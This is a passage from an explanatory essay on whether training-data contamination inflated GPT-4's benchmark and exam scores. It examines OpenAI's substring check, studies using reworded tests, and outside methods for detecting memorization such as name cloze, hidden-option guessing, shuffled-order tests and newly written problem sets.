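Tests of later models help separate the effects of date, difficulty and exposure, although they can't show what GPT-4 itself had memorized. Jain and colleagues tested dozens of models on contest problems from May 2023 to May 2024, almost all from LeetCode or AtCoder, a Japanese contest site. GPT-4o, a 2024 model from OpenAI, did worse on LeetCode problems from November 2023 onward, the month they give as its cutoff. One DeepSeek model solved about 60% of the LeetCode problems from May 2023 and almost none of those from September. The monthly figures are noisy because there were fewer than 20 LeetCode problems a month on average, but noise is unlikely to explain a drop that large.

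GPT-4 Turbo serves as a control because its training data ended in April 2023, before any of these problems came out. Contamination should therefore not make its scores drop over the period. Jain and colleagues saw no drastic change in them, which makes it unlikely that LeetCode had suddenly become much harder. Anthropic's Claude 3 models, with a cutoff of August 2023, showed no drastic change either. A cutoff in the middle of the period therefore doesn't always produce a drop, perhaps because developers differ in how much contest material they collect.

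On AtCoder, results stayed fairly stable for all models, including those whose scores dropped on LeetCode. This may be because the training data contained fewer AtCoder solutions. A model can show strong signs of contamination on one site and hardly any on another with the same kind of task. The size of GPT-4's drop on Codeforces therefore does not show how much its other scores were inflated.

In *Perish or Flourish?*, Lang, Lang and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o the same 721 LeetCode problems to solve in Java, Scala, OCaml and Haskell. On problems released after the model's training cutoff, the Java pass rate was 32.8%, down from 52.0%, and the Scala pass rate was 21.6%, down from 35.8%, but the rates in OCaml and Haskell stayed roughly level.

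Harder problems should have lowered the pass rate in all four languages. GPT-4o's pass rate in OCaml had room to fall, since it was 36.2% overall, close to the 38.8% in Scala. The Scala figures for before and after the cutoff are both below that overall rate, so they must cover particular periods rather than all the problems on each side of the cutoff. The researchers divided the problems into six periods averaging about 120 problems each, so chance could account for several percentage points of the difference.

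LeetCode doesn't support OCaml or Haskell, so people have little reason to publish LeetCode solutions in them. If GPT-4o had remembered the idea behind an old solution, it could have used that idea in any of the four languages, and the drop should have appeared in all of them. A drop only in languages with many published solutions looks more like memory of the code itself.

The same may have been true of GPT-4, but the evidence on that model doesn't establish it. The evidence supports the narrower claim that exposure to particular Codeforces problems explains a large share of the drop, probably at least half of it on easy problems. Most plausibly, GPT-4 recalled parts of many solutions and worked out the rest, in proportions that varied by problem and can't be determined from pass rates. Comparing GPT-4's accepted Codeforces programs with published ones, as Liu and colleagues did for GPT-3.5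 on LeetCode, would narrow the range of possible proportions, and a search of the training data would show which solutions GPT-4 had seen and how often.

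## How did OpenAI check for contamination, and what could its check miss?

Only OpenAI could search GPT-4's training data, and it searched that data for exam questions. An appendix to the technical report briefly describes the method, a substring match. The check reliably finds exact copies of a question, sometimes finds lightly edited copies, and never finds complete rewordings.

### The procedure

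OpenAI removed all spaces and symbols from the exam questions and the pre-training text, leaving only letters and digits, so that it could find matches despite differences in layout or punctuation. It then picked three random 50-character pieces from each question, or used the whole question if it was shorter. Without spaces, 50 characters is roughly ten English words. If any of the pieces appeared in a training document, OpenAI flagged the question as contaminated. It rescored the exam without the flagged questions and reported the lower of the new score and the original.

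Reporting the lower score made little difference. It lowered only one exam result for GPT-4 with image input, the version in the headlines: SAT Math fell from 710 to 700. On three exams, GRE Writing and the two AP English papers, OpenAI had flagged so much that it could not compute a second score. OpenAI applied the rule only to the exams. On HumanEval, it reported 67.0%, although GPT-4 scored 65.58% without the flagged problems.

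OpenAI acknowledged that it hadn't searched the post-training data, but argued that this dataset was vastly smaller than the pre-training text and unlikely to contain any particular question.

### The chance of missing a copy

Suppose that a fraction f of a question's 50-character pieces appear verbatim in the training data. One random piece fails to match with probability 1 − f, and the check misses the question only if all three fail:

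P(miss) = (1 − f)^3

An exact copy has f = 1, so the check always finds it. Small edits lower f quickly because changing one character alters every piece that includes it. If every 60th character of a copy is changed, a 50-character piece fits in 10 positions within the 59 unchanged characters between two changes. Only 10 of every 60 pieces are therefore unchanged, so f is 1/6 and the check misses the copy with probability (5/6)^3, about 58%.

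For one change every k characters, f is (k − 50)/k if k is above 50, and zero otherwise.

| One character changed in every | f | Chance of a miss |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.75 | 1.6% |
| 100 | 0.50 | 12.5% |
| 75 | 0.33 | 29.6% |
| 60 | 0.17 | 57.9% |
| 50 or fewer | 0 | 100% |

Sampling more pieces of each question would catch more edited copies. Ten pieces instead of three would cut the miss rate in the 60-character example to 16%. More pieces would not help with a full paraphrase or a translation, because no 50-character run survives in either.

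Kaitchup's *The Decontaminated Evaluation of GPT-4* objects that OpenAI checked three of the 1,500 different 50-character pieces that a long bar exam question may contain. But the chance of a miss depends only on f, the fraction of a question's pieces that appear in the training data. If a study site quotes a fifth of a question, the check misses it about half the time, whatever the question's length. Long questions are at greater risk only because people are more likely to quote them in part.

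The check is more likely to catch a question that appears many times in the training data. When several people copy a question imperfectly, a piece that one of them alters may survive in another's version. With five copies like the one in the example, edited in unrelated places, the miss rate falls from 58% to about 6%. A model is also most likely to memorize material that appears many times, so the check works best where verbatim recall is the main worry.

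### Reworded questions

In *GPT-4 and professional benchmarks*, Narayanan and Kapoor called OpenAI's method "superficial and sloppy". They pointed out that it wouldn't detect a test problem whose names and numbers had changed. They recommended comparing embeddings, which are lists of numbers computed so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. They conceded that there is no objective point at which two questions become too similar. OpenAI had itself acknowledged that its check could miss matches because of small differences between texts.

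In November 2023, Yang, Chiang and colleagues measured how much reworded questions could raise a score, in *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples*. They had a language model reword every question in a test, checked the result for matching strings, and tried again if any remained. In one example, they reworded a GSM-8K problem about a woman who sells her ducks' eggs. The new version has the same numbers and answer, but the longest string it shares with the original is 20 characters, so OpenAI's check could not have matched the two.

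The researchers then trained small open models on the reworded tests. The 13-billion-parameter versions ended up close to GPT-4 or above it:

| Test | Model | Before | After training on the reworded test | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Llama 2 | 54.8% | 85.9% | 86.4% |
| HumanEval | CodeLlama | 36.0% | 81.1% | 67.0% |
| GSM-8K | Llama 2 | 28.7% | 95.3% | 92.0% |

Llama 2 scored 80.9% on the English MMLU test even when it was trained on a Chinese translation of it. Training on HumanEval solutions translated from Python into C helped much less, and CodeLlama scored 48.2%.

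Yang and colleagues also tested ways to detect the rewordings, using sets of 100 reworded pairs and 100 unrelated pairs. A search for ten-word matches found none of the reworded pairs. They also ran a 50-character check on the HumanEval pairs but published no separate score for it. Their own method uses embeddings to pick out likely candidates and GPT-4 to judge each one. It scored at least 0.94 on a scale where 1 means no errors. Using this method, they found reworded versions of 18.9% of HumanEval's problems in a sample of The Stack, a public collection of code, and of 8.5% in a sample of RedPajama, a public pre-training dataset.

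GPT-4 probably gained far less than this from any reworded test questions in its training data. Yang and colleagues trained directly on the reworded tests, going through the MMLU questions 16 times, whereas any rewordings in GPT-4's training data would have been mixed in with an enormous amount of unrelated text.

In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026), Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues later tested a more realistic amount of contamination. They trained Olmo 3, a model with public training data, on 10,000 further examples. In one run, 500 of these were reworded murder-mystery puzzles from a reasoning benchmark. Olmo 3 then solved 66.4% of the puzzles it had seen in reworded form and 54.4% of the others. After the same amount of training without any rewordings, it solved 50.0%. Rewordings scattered through pre-training could help less, because the model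 saw these at the very end of training and had little chance to forget them.

Spiesberger and colleagues also searched 1% of Olmo 3's pre-training data and all of its later training data for texts that matched test problems in meaning. They found at least one match for 77.5% of 468 Codeforces problems and for every problem in MBPP, a benchmark of simple Python tasks, even though Olmo 3's developers had tried to remove test material beforehand. GPT-4 was trained on older, different text, so these percentages don't apply to it, but they make it hard to believe that its training text contained few reworded test problems.

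### Questions flagged for the wrong reason

The check can also flag questions that GPT-4 had no real advantage on. OpenAI searched for the question and any accompanying passage but ignored the answer and sometimes the answer options. It acknowledged that this might add false positives.

Training on a test's text can raise a model's score somewhat, even without the answers. In *Investigating Data Contamination for Pre-training Language Models*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2024) trained small versions of GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model, on data to which they had deliberately added test material. On SQuAD, a reading test, the score rose from 9.1 to 9.8 out of 100 when they added only the texts, and to 11.5 when they also added the questions and answers. On a test that asks whether a sentence is positive or negative, accuracy rose from 48.3% to 54.9% with the texts alone, but only to 51.0% with the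 answers as well. All these models were much smaller than GPT-4.

Some matches come from stock phrases. *Language model developers should report train-test overlap* (Zhang, Klyman and colleagues, 2024) sorted the overlaps between common tests and The Pile, a public training dataset. Besides leaked questions, the overlaps included quotations from news, laws and books, and standard exam wording such as the LSAT's "Which one of the following could be a complete and accurate list of the". Without spaces, that phrase has 58 characters, so it contains nine overlapping 50-character pieces. It would trigger OpenAI's check about 5% of the time in a 600-character question and 44% of the time in a 100-character one.

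OpenAI's check probably flagged many questions because they quote published texts. It flagged 82% of the multiple-choice questions in AP English Literature and 64% in AP US History, exams that often ask about a quoted text, but only 7% in calculus, 3% in microeconomics and 2% in biology. A match in AP English Literature may mean only that the quoted poem was in GPT-4's training data.

### Reading OpenAI's tables

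OpenAI published the flagged share for each exam, along with separate scores for flagged and unflagged questions. This is a selection:

| Exam or part | Questions | Flagged | Score on flagged | Score on the rest | "Degradation" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRE Writing | 2 | 100% | 66.7% | none left | n/a |
| AP English Literature, multiple choice | 55 | 81.8% | 75.6% | 60.0% | −17.5% |
| AP US History, multiple choice | 55 | 63.6% | 94.3% | 100% | 3.8% |
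| LSAT | 100 | 39.0% | 64.1% | 83.6% | 10.0% |
| GRE Quantitative | 40 | 35.0% | 71.4% | 88.5% | 7.2% |
| MKSAP (medical question bank) | 1,080 | 18.5% | 73.0% | 75.1% | 0.5% |
| AMC 12 (math contest) | 25 | 4.0% | 0% | 41.7% | 4.2% |

OpenAI reports 73% contamination for AP US History as a whole. It flagged 39 of the 60 questions, or 65%, so it evidently weighted the questions by their marks to get 73%. Kaitchup puts the flagged share across all the exams at 13.2%.

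The last column is not what its caption describes. According to the caption, it is the score on unflagged questions minus the score on flagged ones, which for the LSAT would be 83.6 − 64.1 = 19.5. The table has 10.01%. That number is the relative change from the overall score (76.0%) to the clean score, meaning the score on unflagged questions:

(clean − overall) / overall = (83.61 − 76.00) / 76.00 = 10.01%

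The same formula gives the −17.50% for AP English Literature and the −2.12% that OpenAI reports for HumanEval. The column's name is confusing, because a positive "degradation" means that GPT-4 scored higher without the flagged questions.

The difference matters because the relative change depends on how many questions OpenAI flagged. If c is the flagged share, the overall score is c × flagged + (1 − c) × clean, and therefore

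clean − overall = c × (clean − flagged)

On the AMC 12, OpenAI flagged a single question, which GPT-4 got wrong. The 42-point gap between its scores on flagged and unflagged questions appears in the "degradation" column as only 4.2%. A large advantage on a few flagged questions would be just as hard to see there. The column shows reasonably well how much the flagged questions changed the published score, but it is a poor guide to whether having seen a question helped GPT-4 answer it.

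OpenAI flagged 25% of HumanEval's 164 problems. Its published scores for the full test and for the unflagged problems imply that GPT-4 solved about 71% of the flagged problems and 66% of the rest. With only 41 flagged problems, that gap is consistent with anything from no benefit from contamination to a benefit of about 20 points. Even a 20-point benefit would have added only five points to the overall score.

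OpenAI checked 1,000 random questions from each of MMLU and GSM-8K and flagged about 0.6% and 1% as contaminated, respectively. It did not publish scores that excluded the flagged questions for either benchmark. Yang and colleagues note that Meta, using a different matching rule on Llama 2's training data, classed over 10% of MMLU's questions as highly contaminated. OpenAI's lower figure could mean that its training data contained fewer of the questions or that its rule missed more of them.

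OpenAI found no matches for the bar exam. (Its table lists 400 questions, but 400 is the maximum score. A full exam has 200 multiple-choice questions and eight written tasks.) The lack of matches is good evidence against near-verbatim copies, because if ten of the questions had been in the training data with one character in 60 changed, the chance of flagging none would be about 0.4%. It is no evidence against reworded copies. Narayanan and Kapoor inferred from Casetext and Stanford's involvement that GPT-4 had taken a new exam, which would also explain why there were no matches.

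None of OpenAI's 166 LeetCode problems produced a match either. People copy LeetCode problem statements all over the web, so a sample of old problems should have produced many matches. OpenAI most likely picked problems published after the training cutoff.

### Why the scores moved both ways

OpenAI noted that the degradation was generally small and "as often positive as negative", and concluded that contamination had not substantially distorted the results. Its description of the degradation is right. Thirty-four exam parts had both flagged and unflagged questions. GPT-4 did better on the flagged questions in 17 of them, worse in 16 and equally well in one.

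Chance accounts for much of this because most of the groups are small. On the LSAT, GPT-4 answered 25 of 39 flagged questions correctly and 51 of the other 61. A gap that large would arise by luck about 3% of the time, so 34 comparisons should produce about one.

The medical question bank, MKSAP, is the most informative exam because it is by far the largest. OpenAI flagged 200 of its 1,080 questions, and GPT-4 scored two points lower on them than on the rest, with a margin of error of about seven points. If the two groups were equally hard and the flags were accurate, having seen the questions is unlikely to have raised GPT-4's score on them by more than five points. A five-point gain on about a fifth of the questions would have raised the overall score by about one point.

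But the flags may well have been inaccurate, which would also produce small gaps in both directions. Suppose GPT-4's training data contained only half of the flagged questions, along with 30% of the unflagged ones, which the check had missed. If training on a question raised GPT-4's score on such questions by 20 points, the gap between flagged and unflagged questions would be only 20 × (0.5 − 0.3) = 4 points. Differences in difficulty between the two groups could easily hide a gap of that size.

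There is reason to expect such differences. Kaitchup points out that the flagged questions may be the hardest ones, and that no human has taken an LSAT with 39% of its questions removed, so the clean score of 169 is hard to interpret. The stock LSAT phrase that Zhang and colleagues found comes from the exam's logic puzzles, which were difficult for language models at the time. If the check flagged a disproportionate share of those puzzles, GPT-4 would do worse on flagged questions whether or not it had seen them. OpenAI didn't publish which questions it flagged.

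The developers of GPT-3 and of Google's PaLM had also compared clean and flagged questions and concluded that the difference was mostly small, according to *A Comprehensive Survey of Contamination Detection Methods in Large Language Models* (2024). In *Evaluation data contamination in LLMs*, Singh, Kocyigit and colleagues (2024) tested this kind of conclusion on seven models whose training data they could search. They tried several matching rules on 13 benchmarks and measured how far each model's overall score exceeded its score on the clean questions alone.

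They concluded that many prominent releases had underestimated the effect of contamination, probably because their rules missed matches. Rules that required matches longer than eight tokens (words or pieces of words) missed contaminated questions, and even a single occurrence in the training data could matter. OpenAI's check required a 50-character match, which is usually longer than eight tokens, so it could have missed contaminated questions too. Larger models also benefited more from contamination where they still had room to improve, so it may have especially helped a model of GPT-4's size.

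Singh and colleagues acknowledge that comparing flagged and clean questions shows only a correlation. Their method also favors whichever rule yields the largest apparent benefit, so it is more likely to find one. A high flagged share doesn't always come with a benefit. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Meta flagged 52% of Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, but estimated virtually no effect on the score. On HellaSwag, a test of everyday common sense, both the flagged share and the estimated benefit were high.

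OpenAI's tables are fairly good evidence that verbatim copies of exam questions in the training data did little to raise GPT-4's exam scores overall. They don't support the broader conclusion that contamination in general had little effect, because the "clean" group may contain many questions that GPT-4 had seen in another form.

### Benchmarks known to be in the training data

The check did catch one large leak, portions of BIG-bench that had accidentally entered the training data. BIG-bench's creators had tried to prevent this with a canary string, a long random identifier placed in the benchmark's files. A developer can search its data for the string and discard every document that contains it. *BetterBench* (2024), which sets out good practice for benchmarks, explains that outsiders can also use the string to identify models trained on the marked files.

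GPT-4 did learn the canary string. jmason.ie's *Canary Contamination in GPT-4* (2024) relays a test in which GPT-4's base model, the version before post-training, reproduced it. The model also recalled large portions of the code for four of the 19 BIG-bench tasks tested, including one on simple arithmetic. The string alone would be weaker evidence of contamination. Zhang and colleagues point out that people sometimes quote it on pages that contain none of the tasks, whereas the recalled code must have come from the tasks themselves or from copies.

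A canary string protects a benchmark only if every copy still carries it and developers filter for it. The exam papers and practice books that OpenAI used would rarely have had one. OpenAI took more care with HellaSwag, keeping the public validation questions out of training and taking its official score from a secret set. GPT-4 scored 95.6% on the validation questions and 95.3% on the secret set.

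OpenAI, by contrast, deliberately included GSM-8K and MATH questions in GPT-4's training data. It took them from the benchmarks' training sets, which developers may use for this purpose, and not from the separate test sets, which should be kept out of training. Using them was legitimate, and they made up a tiny fraction of the training data, but their inclusion makes GPT-4's 35-point lead over GPT-3.5 on GSM-8K harder to interpret.

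Training data can also contain questions very similar to the test questions, even when the test set itself is kept out. Yang and colleagues found reworded versions of 79 of MATH's 5,000 test questions in MATH's own training set. In GSM-8K, they found a training question and a test question about family members' ages that differ only in the names and numbers. OpenAI's search for GSM-8K test questions would probably have missed such pairs.

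### What developers publish now

OpenAI's check had faults, but most developers offered less. Zhang and colleagues reviewed the flagship models of 30 developers in 2024 and found that nine had published enough to judge the overlap between training and test data. OpenAI, with GPT-4, was one of the nine, but it was not one of the four that had released the data itself.

Developers have since moved beyond exact matching in different ways. In its later work on programming contests, OpenAI searched the training data for similar content. Google looks for the text of benchmark questions instead of filtering by canary string, according to the discussion under *reasons to care about canary strings*. This catches questions quoted without the string but can miss other material about a benchmark that the string would have marked, and the post argues for using both methods. Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Anthropic's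 Claude Opus 4.5 can reproduce BIG-bench's string.

*Benchmark Contamination* summarizes the case-by-case approach in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its model Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic filters its training data, using digital fingerprints to find copies of test images, but treats some leakage as inevitable. For SWE-bench, a test of fixing bugs in real software, it also has a Claude model compare each fix with the reference solution and rate from 0 to 1 how likely it is that the fix was memorized. This can detect recall that a text search would miss. However, two programmers working independently may fix a simple bug in the same way, so a close resemblance to the reference doesn't prove that the model remembered it.

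## What could outsiders learn about the training data without seeing it?

Only OpenAI could search the training text, so outsiders had to infer what was in it from GPT-4's answers. During 2023, several groups devised questions that a model was unlikely to answer correctly unless it had been trained on a particular text. A correct answer is good evidence that the text, or a copy of part of it, was in the training data, but a wrong answer is much weaker evidence that it wasn't, because a model can't reproduce most of its training text and may still have learned from the parts it can't reproduce.

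### Missing names in novels

In *Speak, Memory*, Chang, Soni and colleagues (2023) tried to find out which novels were in GPT-4's training data. They drew 100 short passages from each of 571 works of fiction, each passage containing one person's name and no other names. They blanked out the name and asked GPT-4 to supply it, a task they call a name cloze. In one passage, somebody comes through a door with a cup of tea, and the missing name is "Gerty".

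GPT-4 correctly filled in the missing name in 98% of the passages from *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland*, 76% of those from the first Harry Potter book and 57% of those from *1984*. Always answering "Mary", the most common name, would be right 0.6% of the time, and one of the researchers, working from the passages alone, got none right. GPT-4 averaged 24% on novels published before 1923 and about the same on science fiction and fantasy, but only 2% on English-language fiction from outside the US and UK.

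An older model, BERT, served as a control because its training text is public. It scored close to zero on GPT-4's highest-scoring books, except *Fifty Shades of Grey*, where it got 13%. The researchers checked BERT's training text and found the novel there.

A high score doesn't show that OpenAI trained GPT-4 on the whole book. GPT-4 did better on books whose sentences turn up more often in web searches, and many of those sentences are quotations on review sites and in study guides. The rank correlation with Google results was 0.74 for books from before 1928 and 0.37 for later ones. A model that only recognizes the book can also guess that the missing name is the main character's, which must raise the score for *Alice*.

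In further tests by Chang and colleagues, familiarity with a book helped GPT-4 a great deal when the answer was a fact about the book, but little or not at all when it had to interpret a passage. When guessing a book's year of publication from a passage, GPT-4 was off by an average of 0.6 years for the most familiar tenth of the books and 14.5 years for the least familiar tenth. The researchers also had it estimate how much time passes within a passage, which a reader has to work out from the text. Its estimates correlated better with human ones for the familiar books (0.50 against 0.27), but the difference could be due to chance, and it vanished when they compared the top and bottom fifths.

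### Finishing a test item

In *Time Travel in LLMs*, Golchin and Surdeanu (2023) gave GPT-4 the opening of a dataset item, named the dataset, and told the model to write the rest exactly as it appears there. They tried ten random items from each dataset's training set and ten from its test or validation set. If GPT-4 reproduced one item exactly or two almost exactly, they counted that set as contaminated.

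By this rule, GPT-4's training data included test or validation items from three of the seven datasets: AG News, a set of news stories; XSum, a set of news stories with short summaries; and WNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another. OpenAI hadn't reported scores on any of the three, so the finding isn't direct evidence about the disputed results.

The method can detect material known to be in a model's training data. GPT-4 came close to reproducing at least two problems from the training set of GSM-8K, which OpenAI had admitted to using. The researchers also gave GPT-3.5 extra training on parts of three datasets, and it then reproduced at least one item from each.

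Their headline accuracy is less informative because it measures only agreement with two human experts who applied the same rule. They report that an automatic version of the rule, with GPT-4 judging what counts as a match, agreed with the experts in all 14 cases for GPT-4. Nobody could check either the automatic or the human verdicts against the training data.

Some exact matches may also be good guesses. In one WNLI item, a dog chases a cat up a tree and "it waited at the top". GPT-4 was told that the second sentence follows from the first, and it wrote that the cat waited at the top, which matched the dataset word for word. Anyone who knows that WNLI items usually replace a pronoun with a noun could have written the same sentence. When the researchers left out the dataset's name, GPT-4 wrote something longer and different, but the name helps a model follow the dataset's format as well as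 recall its text.

Ten items is also a small sample. If GPT-4 could recite 5% of the items on a test, a random sample of ten would include none of them about 60% of the time (0.95^10).

In *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems*, Nori, King and colleagues (2023) applied a similar test to practice questions for the USMLE, the US medical licensing exam. One of the five researchers worked at OpenAI and the rest at Microsoft, but they too tested for memorization without examining the training data. They gave GPT-4 the first half of each question and measured the Levenshtein distance between its continuation and the actual second half. This distance is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one text into the other.

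similarity = 1 − distance / largest possible distance

"Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems" counted a similarity of 0.95 or more as a near-exact match, which allows at most 15 wrong characters in 300. GPT-4 reproduced 17% of the questions from the reading test SQuAD 2.0 with 99% overlap. It didn't reach 50% overlap on any of the USMLE questions.

Nori and colleagues describe the test as having "high precision but unknown recall". A match almost certainly means that GPT-4 had seen the question, but nobody knows how often the test misses questions the model had seen. Post-training might hide some of them. When Golchin and Surdeanu tried an older method, which asks for the first items of a dataset, GPT-4 didn't produce the items for any of the 14 dataset parts. They suspected that OpenAI's safeguards against reproducing copyrighted text had blocked the output.

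The origin of the medical questions is therefore at least as important as the memorization test. The researchers bought 2,173 questions from the organization that sets the exam and took 376 from files on the exam's public website. GPT-4 answered 86.65% of the purchased questions and 86.70% of the public ones correctly (about 60% is enough to pass). If it had memorized the public questions, it should have done better on them, although with only 376 of them, the comparison could miss an advantage of three or four points.

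The comparison may also be a weak test. The web addresses of the public files contain the date October 2021, a month after GPT-4's training cutoff, so both sets may have been new to it. Purchased questions can also leak onto study sites. Still, such a high score on mostly paywalled questions is some of the best early evidence that GPT-4 could do well on a professional exam without having seen its questions.

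### Guessing a wrong answer

In *Investigating Data Contamination in Modern Benchmarks for Large Language Models*, Deng, Zhao and colleagues (2023) tested for contamination by hiding one wrong option in a multiple-choice question and asking the model to fill it in, given the question and the other options. A model that has never seen the question may still work out the right answer, but it is unlikely to reproduce a specific wrong one. They first removed questions with very similar options, yes-or-no options or mathematical symbols, because the missing option would be easy to infer.

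The table gives the share of hidden options that each model reproduced word for word.

| Benchmark | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | Mistral 7B | Llama 2 13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 57% | 52% | 1% | 0% |
| WinoGrande | 12% | 9% | 3% | 1% |
| TruthfulQA | 10% | 12% | 15% | 2% |
| HellaSwag | 2% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| OpenbookQA | 1% | 1% | 10% | 4% |
| PIQA | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

MMLU, one of OpenAI's main benchmarks for GPT-4, stands out. To confirm that their method responds to contamination, Deng and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 further on MMLU's test questions, after which it reproduced nearly all of the hidden answer options.

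Examiners don't pick wrong answers at random, though, and some are easy to guess. One question asks which of four choices is not a nonstate actor that threatens the United States. The right answer is China, and GPT-3.5 correctly supplied the hidden option, "Drug traffickers", as plenty of people would have. The near-zero scores of the smaller models don't rule out such guesses, because Deng and colleagues found that most of the other open models they tried tended to give the correct answer to the question instead of the hidden option, however the researchers phrased the instructions.

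*Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) describes the same test on newly generated questions in machine learning and finance, which gives some idea of how often a model guesses a hidden option it hasn't seen. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 still got a small percentage of the hidden options right, perhaps because of patterns in the questions. All three got a much higher percentage right on older public benchmarks. These models are much stronger than GPT-4, so if they rarely guess correctly, GPT-4 probably didn't reach 57% by guessing. The comparison isn't exact, since MMLU's wrong answers may be more predictable than those in the new questions.

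GPT-4's 57% is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's substring match, which can't miss an exact copy but flagged only about 0.6% of a sample of MMLU questions. The training text may have contained study pages that reworded the questions but kept the answer options. OpenAI's search could have missed those pages because it sometimes left out the options. The questions could also have been in the post-training data, which OpenAI didn't search. A third possibility is that more of the 57% was guesswork than the newer results suggest.

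The same disagreement appears in tests of later models. In *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026), a search for overlapping text flagged 13.8% of 513 MMLU questions, while asking six models to supply missing options and words flagged an average of 72.5%. The second figure depends heavily on what counts as a match. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, partly reconstructed the hidden text for 76.6% of the questions but never reproduced it exactly. Partial matches are much easier to produce by guessing, so 72.5% probably overestimates what the models had seen.

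### A preference for the published order

Unlike these tests, the one in *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models* (Oren, Meister and colleagues, 2023) has a known rate of false alarms. It relies on the fact that most benchmarks list their questions in an arbitrary order. A model that was never trained on the list should not assign the published order a higher probability than any other, but a model trained on the file might, because it may have learned which question follows which.

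A language model assigns a probability to each token given the tokens before it. The logarithms of these probabilities add up to a score for the whole text:

log p(text) = log p(token 1) + log p(token 2 | token 1) + …

To run the test, researchers compute this score for the benchmark in its published order, then shuffle the questions m times and score every shuffled version. If b of the shuffled versions score higher than the published one, then

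p-value = (b + 1) / (m + 1)

If the model never saw the benchmark, the published order is equally likely to rank anywhere among the m + 1 orders. With 99 shuffles, it has a 1 in 100 chance of coming first, in which case b is 0 and the p-value is 0.01. A researcher who reports contamination only when the p-value is 0.01 or less will therefore wrongly flag at most 1% of uncontaminated models.

This version can never produce a p-value below 1/(m + 1), and every shuffle means scoring the entire benchmark again. Oren and colleagues therefore also split the benchmark into about 50 blocks of neighboring questions and shuffled only within each block. For each block, they calculated

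s = log p(published order) − average log p(shuffled orders)

Without contamination, s should average zero across the blocks, and a t-test shows whether the actual average is too high to be chance. In one case the test gave a p-value of about 2 in 100 billion. The simpler version would have needed some 100 billion shuffles to produce a value that low.

Researchers tried a contamination test on a small model they had trained themselves, with benchmarks of up to about 1,000 questions planted in its training data. The test reliably detected benchmarks that appeared ten times or more and sometimes detected one that appeared only twice. They then ran it on four public models and found little sign of pervasive contamination.

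The guarantee may not hold if a benchmark's creators sorted it by topic, since a model may assign that order a higher probability simply because similar questions are grouped together. The test also misses questions that reached the training data on separate pages and in no particular order, as Codeforces problems would have.

Nobody outside OpenAI could run this test on GPT-4, because it requires the probability of every token in a text that the researcher supplies. OpenAI's public interface returned GPT-4's words without their probabilities, which Chang and colleagues give as a reason for choosing the name cloze. Researchers could not estimate the probabilities by asking GPT-4 for the same text many times, because even if each token had a one-in-two chance, a 200-token passage would come up about once in 10^60 tries. OpenAI could have run the test itself, or given a few researchers the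 probabilities, without revealing any of the training text.

### Writing new questions

Researchers can check for contamination by writing new questions that are as hard as the old ones and comparing a model's scores on the two sets. In *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) did this for GSM-8K, on which OpenAI had reported a score of 92.0% for GPT-4. They work at Scale AI, a company that supplies training data, and paid people to write a matching set of 1,205 problems, called GSM1k, without help from language models.

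The comparison depends on the new problems being as hard as the old ones, and the researchers took more care over this than most. They asked for problems with the same spread in the number of solution steps as GSM-8K, then discarded some to match the size of the answers too. People shown four GSM-8K problems and one new one picked out the new one 21.8% of the time, against 20% by chance. Given 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.1 old problems and 4.4 new ones. Two language models from before GSM-8K's publication did about equally well on both sets.

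Several families of models did worse on the new problems, notably Microsoft's Phi and most of Mistral's models. The largest drop was 8% in the current version of the study, down from 13% in the first version. OpenAI's GPT models, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude showed little or no drop.

GPT-4 did not do visibly worse on GSM1k, whose problems were written after its training, as a model that depended on recall would have. This is good evidence that it wasn't reciting answers to GSM-8K's test problems. It does little to weaken the suspicion that GPT-4's other scores were inflated, for three reasons. GPT-4's practice on GSM-8K's training set should help equally on GSM1k, so the comparison can't detect that benefit. Any drop would also have been small, because a model that can solve 92% of such problems unaided can gain at most eight points from memorizing the rest. Finally, grade-school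 arithmetic is a poor guide to tests of factual knowledge, where a model can't work out an answer it hasn't memorized.

A new version of MMLU would be more informative about those, but its results are harder to interpret. *MMLU-CF* (2024) presents a set of multiple-choice questions meant to be free of contamination. Qwen2.5-72B, a strong open model from Alibaba, scored 71.6% on it, compared with 88.0% on the original MMLU. The researchers attribute the difference to the new test being both challenging and uncontaminated. Without evidence that the two tests are equally difficult, we can't tell how much of the drop comes from each cause.

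GSM1k cost about $180,000, or roughly $150 per problem in the final set. An equivalent for the bar exam or the LSAT would presumably cost much more per question, because it would need experts to write the questions and human test-takers to confirm their difficulty.

### Having seen a question and gaining from it

The tests that ask for a name, an ending or a wrong option can show that GPT-4 had probably seen a text, while GSM1k measures whether a model does as well on new questions. Zhang and colleagues found that signs of exposure and drops in score didn't always occur together. The developers of Llemma, an open model for mathematics, had found a few GSM-8K problems in its training data, yet Llemma did about as well on the new problems. Another model, Math-Shepherd, had one of the largest drops, although it assigned fairly low probabilities to the text of the GSM-8K test problems, which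 suggests that it hadn't memorized them. The researchers think that a later stage of its training may have leaked the reasoning behind the solutions.

Across all the models analyzed, those that assigned a higher probability to the old test tended to have larger drops in score, but the rank correlation was only 0.36. Developers can inflate a score without training on the test, for instance by collecting similar problems or by releasing whichever version does best on the benchmark.

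Later research on detection gives more reason to distrust negative results than positive ones. *Does Data Contamination Detection Work (Well) for LLMs?* tested three common assumptions about how a model's output differs between texts it has and hasn't seen. Methods based on these assumptions could do no better than random guessing, even on datasets the models had trained on. A model may therefore have trained on a test question without showing any measurable trace of it. *Towards Data Contamination Detection for Modern Large Language Models* (2024) adds that researchers have validated many detection methods on older benchmarks, while developers now compete on harder ones in mathematics and programming. Golchin and Surdeanu, for example, validated their method on news stories and sentence pairs, and a method that works on those may not work on an exam.

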